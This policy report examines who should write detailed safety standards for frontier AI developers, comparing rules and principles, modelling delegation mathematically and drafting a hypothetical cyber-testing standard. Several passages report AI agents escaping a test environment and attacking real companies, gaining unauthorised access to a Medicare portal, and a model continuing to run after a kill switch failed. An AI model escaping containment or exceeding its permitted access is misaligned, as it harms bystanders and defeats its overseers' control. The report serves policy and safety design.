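# Who should draft detailed safety standards for frontier AI developers under a principles-based regulator

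## The question and the terms it uses

Under principles-based regulation, a public authority sets broad duties and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. Researchers have proposed it for frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available. One such duty might require a developer to test a new model for dangerous cyber capability before using it internally or releasing it. By September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, had backed a Finland-led call for mandatory testing before release, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. But before a company can run such a test or an inspector can check it, somebody has to define what an adequate test is. This report asks who should write those detailed standards.

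Detailed standards have a lot to cover. Cyber capability, for example, includes solving short hacking puzzles with known answers, finding unknown flaws in widely used software, and working through a simulated company network from initial access to the payroll database. A model may solve the puzzles easily but make no progress on the network, so a developer free to choose the tasks could choose those likely to give favorable results.

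A test's result depends as much on the testers' effort as on the choice of tasks. If a model breaks into its target in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The result also depends on which tools the model may use, how much computing the testers pay for, and whether they switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse. Two honest teams could therefore test the same model and reach opposite findings.

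The developer's own staff, a government team or a hired outsider then has to run the test, and they need somewhere safe to run it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked real companies, so the specification should also cover containment.

The hardest detail to settle may be which test result should forbid a model's use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts offensive cyber capability among the dangers that justify regulating frontier models, but it also notes that automated discovery of software flaws could help defenders more than attackers if defenders find and patch the flaws first. A high score is therefore not by itself a reason to withhold a model. The paper describes a range of responses between unrestricted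 release and no release, and recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model emerges after release. Someone has to decide which response a given score calls for, and how much a model can change before it counts as new.

### The terms

A principle is a binding duty that names an outcome or a quality and leaves the developer to work out how to achieve it. The cyber-testing duty does not fit this definition perfectly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an almost identical sentence as an example of a rule, a requirement that prescribes or prohibits specific behaviour. Its example of a principle, that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, is vaguer. Calling the duty a rule is reasonable, since anyone can check whether a test took place. But nobody can check whether the test was any good without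 further text, so the duty works as a principle on test quality. The paper treats rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum and places each requirement on it separately, because a single regime can be strict about one thing and loose about another.

A detailed standard is a written specification of what to do, measure or document, precise enough for an outsider to check. For the cyber duty it would list the tasks, fix the number of attempts, say who may act as tester and perhaps set the score at which release stops. (American legal scholarship often uses "standard" for the opposite, a loose requirement such as "drive reasonably", which can make the literature confusing.)

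A principles-based regulator enforces mainly principles and writes few detailed rules, so detailed standards have to come from elsewhere. They could come from a sector body, an organisation outside the regulator that drafts standards for one industry. Its practitioner members work, or recently worked, for the firms the standards cover. Its consumer members represent users or the wider public exposed to the risk, and have no stake in those firms. A self-regulatory organisation, by contrast, is funded by an industry and both writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public authority. Sector bodies, self-regulatory organisations and regulators are all open to capture, in which their decisions come to favour the interests of the firms they cover.

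Delegation means handing the drafting of detailed standards to a body other than the regulator. The regulator may or may not keep the power to take the drafting back.

The law can give firms a reason to follow a voluntary standard. Under a presumption of conformity, the law presumes that a firm following a recognised standard has met the corresponding legal duty, unless someone shows otherwise. In a dispute with the regulator, a developer that had run the recognised cyber test would not have to argue that the test was good enough, as it would if it had designed its own. In the EU, as Schuett and colleagues explain, standards from officially appointed bodies have this effect, so their drafters have considerable power even though the standards are voluntary.

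### Three levels of requirement

A requirement can be set at any of three levels, which Schuett and colleagues call legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. They admit that this scheme is a simplification and leaves out, for example, constitutional law. An invented example shows how the cyber-testing duty might become more detailed from legislation down to voluntary standards.

| Level | Who writes it | How the duty might read |
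|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Congress, the UK Parliament, or the EU's Parliament and Council | Developers must test new models for dangerous capabilities before use |
| Regulation | A ministry, agency or regulator | Cyber tests must include attacks on a simulated network; people outside the development team must run them |
| Voluntary standard | A standard-setting body, private or public | Forty named tasks, fifty attempts at each, safeguards off, results in a fixed format |

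An EU "Regulation", such as the AI Act, counts as legislation in this scheme because the Parliament and the Council pass it. "Regulation" in the narrower sense means the administrative rules that executive bodies issue under such laws, which are secondary legislation in the UK and the European Commission's delegated and implementing acts in the EU.

Text generally gets more specific at each step down, but the AI Act itself sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation to identify the general-purpose models it treats as posing systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26. Schuett and colleagues regard such thresholds as only a first filter, because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

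On their account, a rule-based regime keeps legislation fairly abstract and puts the specifics in the regulator's own rules, at the second level. A principle-based regime stays abstract at both of these levels, and even its voluntary standards may be only a little more specific. If the regulator keeps the principles while a sector body writes checkable standards, the regime is abstract at the top and precise at the bottom, with little in between, so it fits neither type. Hybrids are much more common in practice than pure types, but this one relies mostly on the lowest level.

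### Rules and principles compared

Specific rules usually give firms more certainty than principles do, and they leave a regulator less room for bias or arbitrary treatment. Under a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour, drivers know in advance what the law permits and a camera can catch offenders, whereas drivers told to "drive at a reasonable speed" don't know what speed will be accepted or who will judge it. But Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can spend a great deal just interpreting a long list of very technical requirements, while some principles are easy to comply with.

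Detailed rules give certainty, but they have to be kept up to date. Whoever writes a rule must already know what behaviour is adequate, and must rewrite the rule when the answer changes. For example, a list of hacking tasks that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may no longer do so next year, once every new model passes all of them. A duty to test adequately does not become outdated in this way. Legislatures are usually the slowest to change rules, but moving the detail out of legislation does not always make it quick to change. Schuett and colleagues warn that voluntary standards can also take a long time to update, especially where many parties must reach consensus.

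Firms can also game rules by ticking boxes or exploiting the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. In a well-known example, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions when it detected a test but allowed much higher emissions on the road. An AI developer could do something similar with less effort by training a model until it behaves well on a published set of tasks. Principles offer no fixed wording to exploit, but firms may interpret them differently. A cautious firm may do more than it needs to and a reckless one much less, with each believing or claiming that it complies. Principles also shift some of the responsibility for deciding what is safe from policymakers to firms, so it can be unclear who was answerable after an accident.

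A regulator that writes principles instead of rules saves money on drafting but then spends it on supervision. An inspector can enforce a rule mostly by comparing a record with the rule's text, while enforcing a principle requires judging each case individually. For the cyber duty, that takes staff who can tell whether a developer's test was a serious attempt.

Schuett and colleagues draw this comparison largely from a 2018 research paper that Decker wrote for the UK government, and they list general tendencies without quantifying them. The history of nuclear regulation suggests that the right mix of rules and principles changes over time. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. They shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after it had become clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island.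 For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite order, starting with mostly high-level principles and adding more rules as practice matures. Their advice depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are still poorly understood and that many safety practices are still nascent. They also note that nuclear technology came out of the US military, so its regulators started with more expertise than the industry had, which is not the case for AI.

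### The candidate drafters

A legislature can write detailed safety standards into the statute itself, or a regulator can issue them as binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a bill now before the US Congress, as requiring models to meet safety standards that the government sets.

A public technical institute is a state body that studies and tests models but may have no power over the companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known example. It will publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according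 to figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write specifications for all kinds of industries, and ISO already has guidance on AI risk management. A sector body would do similar work for frontier AI alone.

That leaves the developers, who get the job by default if nobody else takes it and have already been doing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety policies by 2024, and 16 companies promised similar ones at a summit in Seoul that year. Such a policy typically sets capability thresholds, commits the company to test for them and specifies the safeguards required when a model reaches one. In setting a threshold, each company decides for itself which test result forbids use.

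These candidates overlap more than their names suggest, and people from the industry are likely to be involved whichever one drafts the standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is a government agency that writes voluntary standards. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, wanted safety standards to come from "multi-stakeholder processes" quick enough to keep pace with the technology.

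As of early December 2026, the UK and the US have not decided who should draft detailed safety standards for frontier AI developers, and the EU has partly decided. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate those risks, and report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets out ways to comply. Neither the UK nor the US federal government has a statutory regulator for frontier AI. The British government wants international agreement first and has given no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026); existing regulators keep their roles for now. In the US, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September that includes internal and external auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set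 their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and finds no consensus in Congress on what a federal law should contain. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that three bills would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. They add that one of these bills would in effect formalise an approval process the administration already runs. If they are right, the federal government already does some of a regulator's work without a statute. Some states have gone ahead on their own, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, mentions frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,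 think the states may still move faster.

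## Which details to delegate, and when delegation beats drafting by the regulator

Schuett and colleagues decide separately for each requirement who should draft the details. A regulator could therefore write its own incident-reporting form and leave the choice of hacking tasks to someone else. They use four questions to set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be, and another four to decide who should supply the details.

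### Eight questions for each requirement

A requirement can safely be more specific when experts can describe and agree on the chain of events that leads to harm, and when they know which behaviour would reduce the risk. A rule that prescribes the wrong behaviour costs money without protecting anyone. A strong need for legal certainty also usually favours specific wording. Loose wording is fairly safe when firms already want what the regulator wants, because they will probably interpret it as intended. Otherwise, the regulator should prescribe behaviour or supervise closely.

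Schuett and colleagues use four questions to choose the drafter. The first is which candidate has the most relevant expertise and information, allowing for what each could still learn. The second is how often the text will need to change and how much trouble each change would cause. The third is whose incentives match the purpose of the requirement. This can count against a regulator as well as against industry, because an agency that cares only about avoiding accidents may ignore the harm to innovation. The fourth is whether the regulator can oversee the drafter. The regulator should hesitate to delegate important details to a body that industry dominates, that works in private and from which it cannot take the job back.

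Schuett and colleagues don't weight the questions in their framework, and for frontier AI the answers conflict. Developers know the most about their models, but they also have the most to gain from an easy test. Schuett and colleagues call the framework "a rather coarse tool", which seems fair.

They tried it on nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023, and the answers varied considerably. Regulators could write detailed reporting requirements themselves, because they routinely collect information and are less likely than a standards body to be swayed by industry. For securing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), drafters could draw on national security experts, who know more than most companies about attacks by states. For preventing misuse, a standards body could set a goal, such as a level of resistance to prompts that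 get round a model's refusals, without saying how to reach it.

Capability-scaling policies, the safety policies in which companies set their own thresholds, were the difficult case. Schuett and colleagues thought that no legislator, regulator or standards body was then ready to specify them. Companies had most of the relevant expertise, as well as private information about what their models could do and how well their safeguards worked. The policies might also need to change faster than outside bodies could usually update them. Little was settled enough to write down, since thresholds were new, testing had no established best practice, and experts disagreed about which safeguards suited which capabilities. Schuett and colleagues therefore advised regulators to begin by overseeing companies' own policies.

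Schuett and colleagues took a similar view of dangerous-capability tests. They wanted even voluntary standards on testing to stay abstract for now, because the best way to draw out what a model can do differs from model to model, and a developer's own staff know what works on theirs. Techniques include giving the model tools, prompting it well or training it further.

Read literally, this advice rules out a sector body that writes forty named hacking tasks. Practitioner members would weaken this objection by bringing in some of the missing expertise, but they would not automatically bring their employers' private test results. A committee with consumer members may also be no quicker than other standards bodies.

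### The seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues based their advice on seven assumptions, and said that a heavier use of rules might be better if any of them came into doubt:

1. The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
3. Developers are best placed to invent new ones.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
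5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging company practices than at writing detailed rules.
7. Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The risks have kept changing. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law-review article that argues for private AI standards, Mueller and Yoo (2025) point to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reportedly matched advanced Western models in early 2025 with much less training computation. Some analysts dispute the reported cost. But newer techniques also let a model gain capability by computing for longer while it answers, which makes training computation an even less reliable guide to danger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked real companies. Someone drafting a cyber-testing standard in 2024 could easily have left out containment.

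Safety practices have matured unevenly. Mueller and Yoo note that a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management, governance and terminology. In 2025 they were still asking whether tests before and after release need different benchmarks. A regulator could probably write a precise rule today about who in a company must approve a release, but would struggle to write one for a hacking test.

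Developers have an advantage in inventing safety practices partly because they have more money. Mueller and Yoo cite private salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs. At that salary, the roughly $10 million annual budget of America's public AI institute would pay for about twelve of them, with almost nothing left for computing. Britain's institute is better funded, so regulators' lack of expertise is worse in some countries than in others. Outsiders still contribute to safety work. MLCommons, a consortium with members from inside and outside industry, develops safety benchmarks, and the British institute tests models at public expense.

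In the summer's attack, a developer's testing harmed other companies. Such harm to outsiders is the main reason to expect developers to spend too little on safety, though the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI spent too little. The voluntary accord on auditors that six technology companies have since signed is weak evidence that their incentives have changed.

The sixth assumption, that regulators are better at judging than at drafting, has the least support. Neither the UK nor the US federal government has a statutory regulator for frontier AI, so there are few judgements to check it against. The assumption also fits badly with the claim that a developer's own staff are uniquely able to draw out a model's abilities. If that claim is true, an inspector who sees a low score cannot easily tell whether the model is weak or the testers made too little effort. Schuett and colleagues suggest that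 regulators consult independent experts where they lack expertise. A detailed standard would also help, because the inspector could at least compare the test with it.

Mueller and Yoo argue that the uncertainty created by vague duties is hardest on small and medium-sized firms, which cannot afford specialists to work out what a regulator will accept. They are writing about AI companies generally, and the point applies less to frontier developers for now, because the leading ones are still few and rich. But DeepSeek R1 came from a Chinese hedge fund, and if capable models become cheaper to train, smaller companies may reach the frontier.

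The evidence supports keeping the top-level duties broad. It gives less support to letting developers set all the details, because their tests can endanger others and a regulator without a detailed standard has little to judge them by.

### The trade-off in numbers

A sector body will usually know more than the regulator about what makes a good test, but want a more lenient one than the regulator would. A simple calculation shows when the benefit of its knowledge outweighs the harm from the leniency.

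The stringency of a test can be measured on a scale from 0, a token exercise, to 1, the strictest test anyone could reasonably run. The right level for the public is θ. The regulator doesn't know θ and treats every point on the scale as equally likely. The sector body knows θ but wants a level lower by b, perhaps because strict tests cost its practitioner members' employers money. If θ − b is negative, it picks 0. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen level and θ, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

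A regulator that drafts without knowing θ does best by choosing 1/2. Its average loss is then the integral of (θ − 1/2)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Suppose instead that the regulator lets the body choose freely. When θ is above b, which happens with probability 1 − b, the body undershoots by b and the loss is b². When θ is below b, the body picks 0 and the loss is θ², which adds b³/3 to the average. The average loss is therefore b²(1 − b) + b³/3 = b² − (2/3)b³.

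The regulator can also delegate above a floor, letting the body choose any level at or above a set minimum. If b is no more than 1/2, the best floor is b. The body then chooses b whenever θ is below 2b. The right answers in that range average b, so the floor is the regulator's best guess for the cases in which it applies. Those cases add 2b³/3 to the average loss. In the other cases, which have probability 1 − 2b, the body undershoots by b as before. The average loss is therefore b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

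| Who chooses the level | Average loss, b = 0.2 | Average loss, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, drafting blind | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Sector body, free choice | 0.035 | 0.117 |
| Sector body, above a floor at b | 0.029 | 0.075 |

With the smaller bias, free delegation cuts the loss by more than half, and adding the floor reduces it modestly further. With the larger bias, free delegation is worse than blind drafting, but delegation with the floor is slightly better. Free delegation beats blind drafting only when b is below about 0.33, whereas delegation with the floor does so for any b below 1/2. At 1/2, the body always picks the floor, which is the level the regulator would have guessed anyway.

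This is the mirror image of a standard result in economics, where a principal lets a better-informed agent decide. In the standard case, the agent wants decisions higher than the principal wants, so the principal sets a cap instead of a floor. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the problem to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work, published more fully as *On The Theory of Delegation*. Holmström proved that, with evenly spread uncertainty, squared losses and a constant bias, the principal does best by offering one unbroken range of permitted decisions. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias vary with the facts. They found that a single range remained best unless the bias was very sensitive to the facts, in which case the principal should offer just two options.

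*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extended the analysis and showed that a single range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. It applied the theory to the regulation of a monopolist with private information and to the design of legislative rules. The principal in the model cannot offer payments that depend on the decision, and a regulator usually cannot pay a sector body to write stricter standards either. An earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), also found threshold limits to be best for small biases when a long-lived principal deals with a series of short-lived agents, which is roughly the situation of a regulator that outlasts several drafting committees.

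A regulator may prefer to accept or reject a finished draft. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) cites a result by Mylovanov that this can work just as well, provided the principal (here, the regulator) chooses what applies after a rejection.

The arithmetic assumes that the sector body knows the right answer. If it is as ignorant as the regulator, it will choose 1/2 − b, and the average loss will be 1/12 + b². With b at 0.2 that is 0.123, well above the loss from blind drafting. In AI testing, the body is probably somewhere between knowing the answer and being ignorant, because it could learn the answer by running experiments. Ball and Gao study an agent who has to work to find out. When the bias is small, the principal should forbid decisions close to the one the agent would make without research, so that an agent who stays ignorant has to settle for a decision it likes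 less. A regulator could do something similar by refusing a generic testing standard that a committee could have written without running any tests. Under certain conditions on the cost of research, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because forbidding those decisions then does her less harm.

Squared losses also treat a test that is too lax as no worse than one that is equally too strict. That is surely wrong for a model that could help someone shut down a hospital network. Suppose instead that being too lax is nine times as bad as being too strict by the same amount, though the ratio could be far higher for a real catastrophe. With b still at 0.2, the blind regulator should now choose 0.75 instead of 0.5, with a loss of 0.188. Free delegation has a loss of 0.312, so it goes from clearly better than blind drafting to clearly worse. Delegation above a floor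 still has the lowest loss, at 0.168, but the best floor rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

The case for delegation weakens as the regulator learns. If research narrows the right answer to a band of width w, the regulator's expected loss from drafting alone is only w²/12, and delegation above a floor is better only while b is less than half of w. A regulator facing a bias of 0.2 should therefore take the drafting back once it has narrowed the answer to two-fifths of the scale, and one facing a bias of 0.4 should do so at four-fifths. Nobody can observe b directly, so these numbers are more useful for showing which option each consideration favors than for making an actual decision.

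### The cyber-testing duty as a draft standard

Schuett and colleagues describe testing requirements that range from a bare duty to use adequate methods up to a complete testing regime. The hypothetical draft below sets out a complete regime for the cyber-testing duty and marks each clause as either a technical matter, which evidence could settle, or a judgement about acceptable risk.

| Clause | Kind | Reason |
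|---|---|---|
| 1. The test has forty named tasks: twenty puzzles, twelve searches for unknown software flaws and eight simulated company networks | Technical | Specialists can check whether the tasks separate strong models from weak ones |
| 2. Testers make fifty attempts at each task | Acceptable risk | The number sets the chance of missing a rare success |
| 3. Testers run every task with the model's safeguards off, then again with them on | Technical | One run measures the model's ability, the other the strength of the safeguards |
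| 4. Testers may spend up to $10,000 on computing for each attempt at a network | Acceptable risk | The budget decides whether the test covers amateurs or well-funded criminals |
| 5. An outside team runs at least half of the attempts | Acceptable risk | More outside testing costs more but makes a flattering result less likely |
| 6. The test network has no route to the internet, and a second team watches it | Technical | Engineers can try to break the containment |
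| 7. The developer records every attempt in a fixed format | Technical | Inspectors need results they can compare |
| 8. The developer may not release a model that takes over any network in more than 5% of attempts | Acceptable risk | The limit decides how much danger the public bears |
| 9. The developer repeats the test after any change that raises the puzzle score by ten points | Acceptable risk | The trigger decides how far a model may drift from the version tested |
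| 10. Approved security teams may use a model that clause 8 holds back | Acceptable risk | The exception weighs help for defenders against the danger of a leak |

Clause 2 looks technical and is the easiest to misjudge. Fifty attempts have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a model that succeeds 2% of the time. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 149 attempts, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. Doing the same for a 1% success rate takes 299. Any statistician can calculate these numbers, but whether a 2% success rate is worth worrying about and how often the public should tolerate a miss are not statistical questions. At $10,000 an attempt, testing all eight networks with the safeguards off costs up to $4 million for fifty attempts each and almost $12 million for 149.

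Other clauses also mix the two kinds. Clause 1 is technical only if somebody has already decided which attacks the test should cover, and clause 6 does not specify how small the chance of escape must be.

### Should a sector body decide acceptable risk?

One argument holds that a regulator may delegate only the technical clauses. Most people a cyber attack would hurt have no connection with the developer. Knowing how to build a good test doesn't give someone the authority to decide how much danger those people should accept. That decision belongs with a legislature or a regulator that answers to them. Practitioner members also have a reason to set lenient limits, since a stricter clause 8 may delay their employers' products.

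The arithmetic partly supports this argument. On technical clauses, the body's knowledge is valuable and b is small, because the regulator and the body want much the same thing. But b is not zero, since a practitioner could favour tasks that their employer's models happen to fail. On limits such as the one in clause 8, b is likely to be larger. Even there, the calculation supports setting a minimum standard rather than banning delegation. The regulator could fix 5% as the highest success rate it will allow and let the body set a lower one.

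Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, would let private drafters write much more than the technical clauses. They want AI to be governed mainly by voluntary standards, written in open processes with many kinds of participant. They claim only that this arrangement is better than traditional regulation as it works in practice, not that it is ideal.

Part of their case is that governments have a poor record of choosing technical standards. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let law enforcement read private communications. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious flaws, and the government dropped it within a few years. A private standard, by contrast, has to attract users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi had better range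 and speed and became the usual choice instead. Standards bodies also compete. Tim Berners-Lee and other early browser developers left the Internet Engineering Task Force because its pace frustrated them, and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

Mueller and Yoo also think private bodies can react faster. EU officials had spent over a year drafting an AI law for systems with a single use when ChatGPT appeared and forced an overhaul. Developers' employees are less likely to be surprised like this. And since private standards can easily apply across borders, a company could build one system to one widely accepted specification.

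The examples about competition are less convincing for safety tests than for wireless networks. Someone with a slow connection notices and can buy something better, but a badly tested model may harm people who were never its customers. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards impose costs without an immediate benefit to the firm, and that firms may choose whichever body writes the easiest ones. They answer that the threat of regulation, bad publicity and lawsuits would discipline companies. A court might treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care. These threats work only if somebody in government can recognise a weak standard and is willing to act on it. A binding principle would supply part of what their scheme lacks, because a developer that ignored the sector body's test would still have to show that its own was adequate.

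They also concede the danger of capture. Large companies employ full-time standards staff, while civil society groups may struggle to send anyone, and participants with less technical knowledge may not see whom a design choice favours. They reply that regulators can be captured too, and that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers have competing interests that keep one another in check. This may hold for AI in general, but it is less reassuring for a body that covers only a handful of frontier developers, all of which would save money if the tests were easier.

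Another objection is that a standard can be written too early. ISO planned a complete architecture for computer networks, with the backing of many governments, before engineers had seen what worked. It proved too complicated, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s it lost out to the simpler internet protocols, which their designers had tested in practice. Mueller and Yoo warn that a premature AI standard could give an illusion of safety. Their warning applies most strongly to clauses 1 and 3, where the science is young, so a clause can be technical and still not be ready to write.

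Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that technical standards can contain value judgements about acceptable risk. A benchmark for bias, for example, implies a view about how much discrimination is tolerable. They think it would be politically untenable to leave such choices to a narrow group without accountability or outside input, but they would bring more interests into the drafting rather than reserve the choices for the state. They also argue that turning a principle into a specification need not hide the ethical question, since a well-run process can give people a place to debate it.

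A strict ban on delegating risk judgements would be hard to apply, because so many clauses combine them with technical decisions. Splitting these clauses is more practical. For clause 2, the regulator would announce that a 2% success rate matters and that testers may miss it no more than one time in twenty, and the sector body would work out that this takes 149 attempts. The regulator would need the body's advice on what each choice costs before it picked the numbers, and enough knowledge of its own to notice unstated risk judgements in a draft. Consumer members could help to catch these if they understand the statistics and have enough votes or publicity for their objections to influence the outcome.

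## Who sits on the drafting body and who pays for it

Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that writing frontier safety standards should involve, at a minimum, AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. They did not say how many seats each group should have or how the members should vote. Consumer representatives will have little influence if they are always outvoted, and they will struggle to argue with other members if only those members have seen the test results.

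### What practitioners know and want

A developer's employee may have worked with a model for months before its release, and may know which safeguards the company tried and abandoned. This knowledge is especially useful for drafting a clause on containment. On 20 September 2026, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Those engineers could tell a committee what went wrong and how to test such a switch. Fladgate also relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents overstepped what independent evaluators considered acceptable, and outsiders presumably know few of the details.

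Practitioners' employers would like standards they already meet. A company that makes fifty attempts at each hacking task has little reason to want a standard that requires 149. But a large developer may also favour a demanding standard if it can afford to comply and a rival can't. Making 149 attempts at each simulated network would cost about $12 million. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a start-up might have to give up.

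The arithmetic on delegation was based on the assumption that the sector body always wants a more lenient test than the public does. If the largest developers dominate the body, it may sometimes want a test that is stricter or more expensive than safety requires. The regulator would then need to set a maximum as well as a minimum for some clauses. Giving smaller developers seats would help prevent needless costs, though their employees would probably resist necessary costs too.

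### Who speaks for the people at risk

Consumers of financial services are usually customers, such as people with mortgages, but the people harmed when an AI model hacks a system may be bystanders. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody who relied on the portal had agreed to take part in an AI company's work.

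Customers and bystanders can want opposite things. A subscriber may want fewer refusals and a quicker release of the next model, while a hospital patient gains little from either and could be harmed if a cyberattack takes down the hospital's network. A consumer group that mostly handles complaints about chatbots would naturally represent the subscriber. Some seats should therefore go to people who would have to deal with an attack, such as hospital security managers, electricity grid operators and volunteers who maintain widely used software. They have interests of their own, but they know what damage an attack can do.

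Independent scientists could represent the public instead. They are more likely than lay members to notice that a list of tasks is too easy, or that fifty attempts will often miss a rare success. However, some of them depend on developers for access to models, grants or their next job, and they have no more of a mandate than practitioners to decide acceptable risk. Lay members don't automatically have that mandate either, and opinion polls can't supply it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if the standards slowed AI development. This is strong support for having standards, but a drafter can't use it to decide whether to forbid release at a 5% success rate or at 1%.

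It makes sense for the drafting body to include both scientists and public members, with scientists leading on the technical clauses and public members leading on those about acceptable risk. Because many clauses involve both, the public members would also need a technical adviser who works for them.

In July 2026, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggested going further and reserving seats for allied governments as well as public-interest organisations, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They argue that the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan will be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body judge international standards. They also want protected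 funding for assessments of effects on rights such as privacy. Such funding would suit a body with a broad remit, but privacy specialists would have less to contribute to a standard on hacking tests.

### Votes on a fifteen-seat body

If a drafting body has fifteen seats and needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to adopt a standard, six practitioners who vote together can block any standard, because only nine other votes remain. If there are only five practitioners, the other ten members can pass a draft without them.

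But those ten must all agree. If each has a 90% chance of supporting a sound, strict draft, and they decide independently, all ten will support it only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Five practitioners with no formal veto would therefore defeat the draft about 65% of the time.

A simple majority of eight votes makes strict drafts easier to pass, but it also helps weak ones, since six practitioners then need only two allies. A double majority avoids this problem by requiring eight votes in all and the support of most non-practitioners. The table compares the three rules. It assumes that all practitioners oppose a strict draft and support a weak one, while each other member independently has a 90% chance of supporting the strict draft and a 20% chance of supporting the weak one.

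| Votes needed | Six practitioners: strict draft passes | Six practitioners: weak draft passes | Five practitioners: strict draft passes | Five practitioners: weak draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0% | 9% | 35% | 3% |
| Eight | 77% | 56% | 93% | 32% |
| Eight, including most non-practitioners | 77% | 2% | 93% | under 1% |

The double majority does at least as well as the other rules in every column. Real votes would differ from the table's assumptions, because practitioners from rival companies will sometimes disagree and public members may follow a colleague they trust. If all the non-practitioners voted the same way, the double majority would pass a strict draft 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, so the body needs public members who think for themselves.

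If the rule is ten votes out of fifteen seats, an absence is in effect a no vote. Volunteers are more likely to miss meetings than people whose employers send them, so it would be safer to count only votes cast and require most of the non-practitioners to be present.

Many standards organisations try to avoid close votes. ISO, for example, works by consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. On paper this rule protects consumer groups as much as companies, but it probably favours companies because sustaining opposition through years of meetings takes money.

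Voting thresholds offer little protection if one side can add members. In 1980, members of the US National Fire Protection Association voted on whether to allow plastic conduit for wiring in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-conduit maker sued under antitrust law and eventually won in the Supreme Court, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A body with fixed seats is harder to pack this way, but it matters more who appoints its members.

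### What consumer members have achieved elsewhere

ANEC, founded in 1995, exists only to represent consumers in European standards work. It sends experts to the technical committees that write the standards, and the EU and the European Free Trade Association pay for it. Its experts can comment on drafts in the two main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, but only the national standards bodies vote.

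ANEC has still had some influence. European safety standards for household appliances used to exclude young children and many disabled people from their intended users. ANEC campaigned against this, and the standards now treat children from the age of eight, and people with reduced physical, sensory or mental capabilities, as possible users. It is hard to say how much of the change ANEC caused. But its case was clear and required little inside knowledge, since anyone could see that children and disabled people use kitchens. A consumer member would find it much harder to spot what a list of hacking tasks leaves out.

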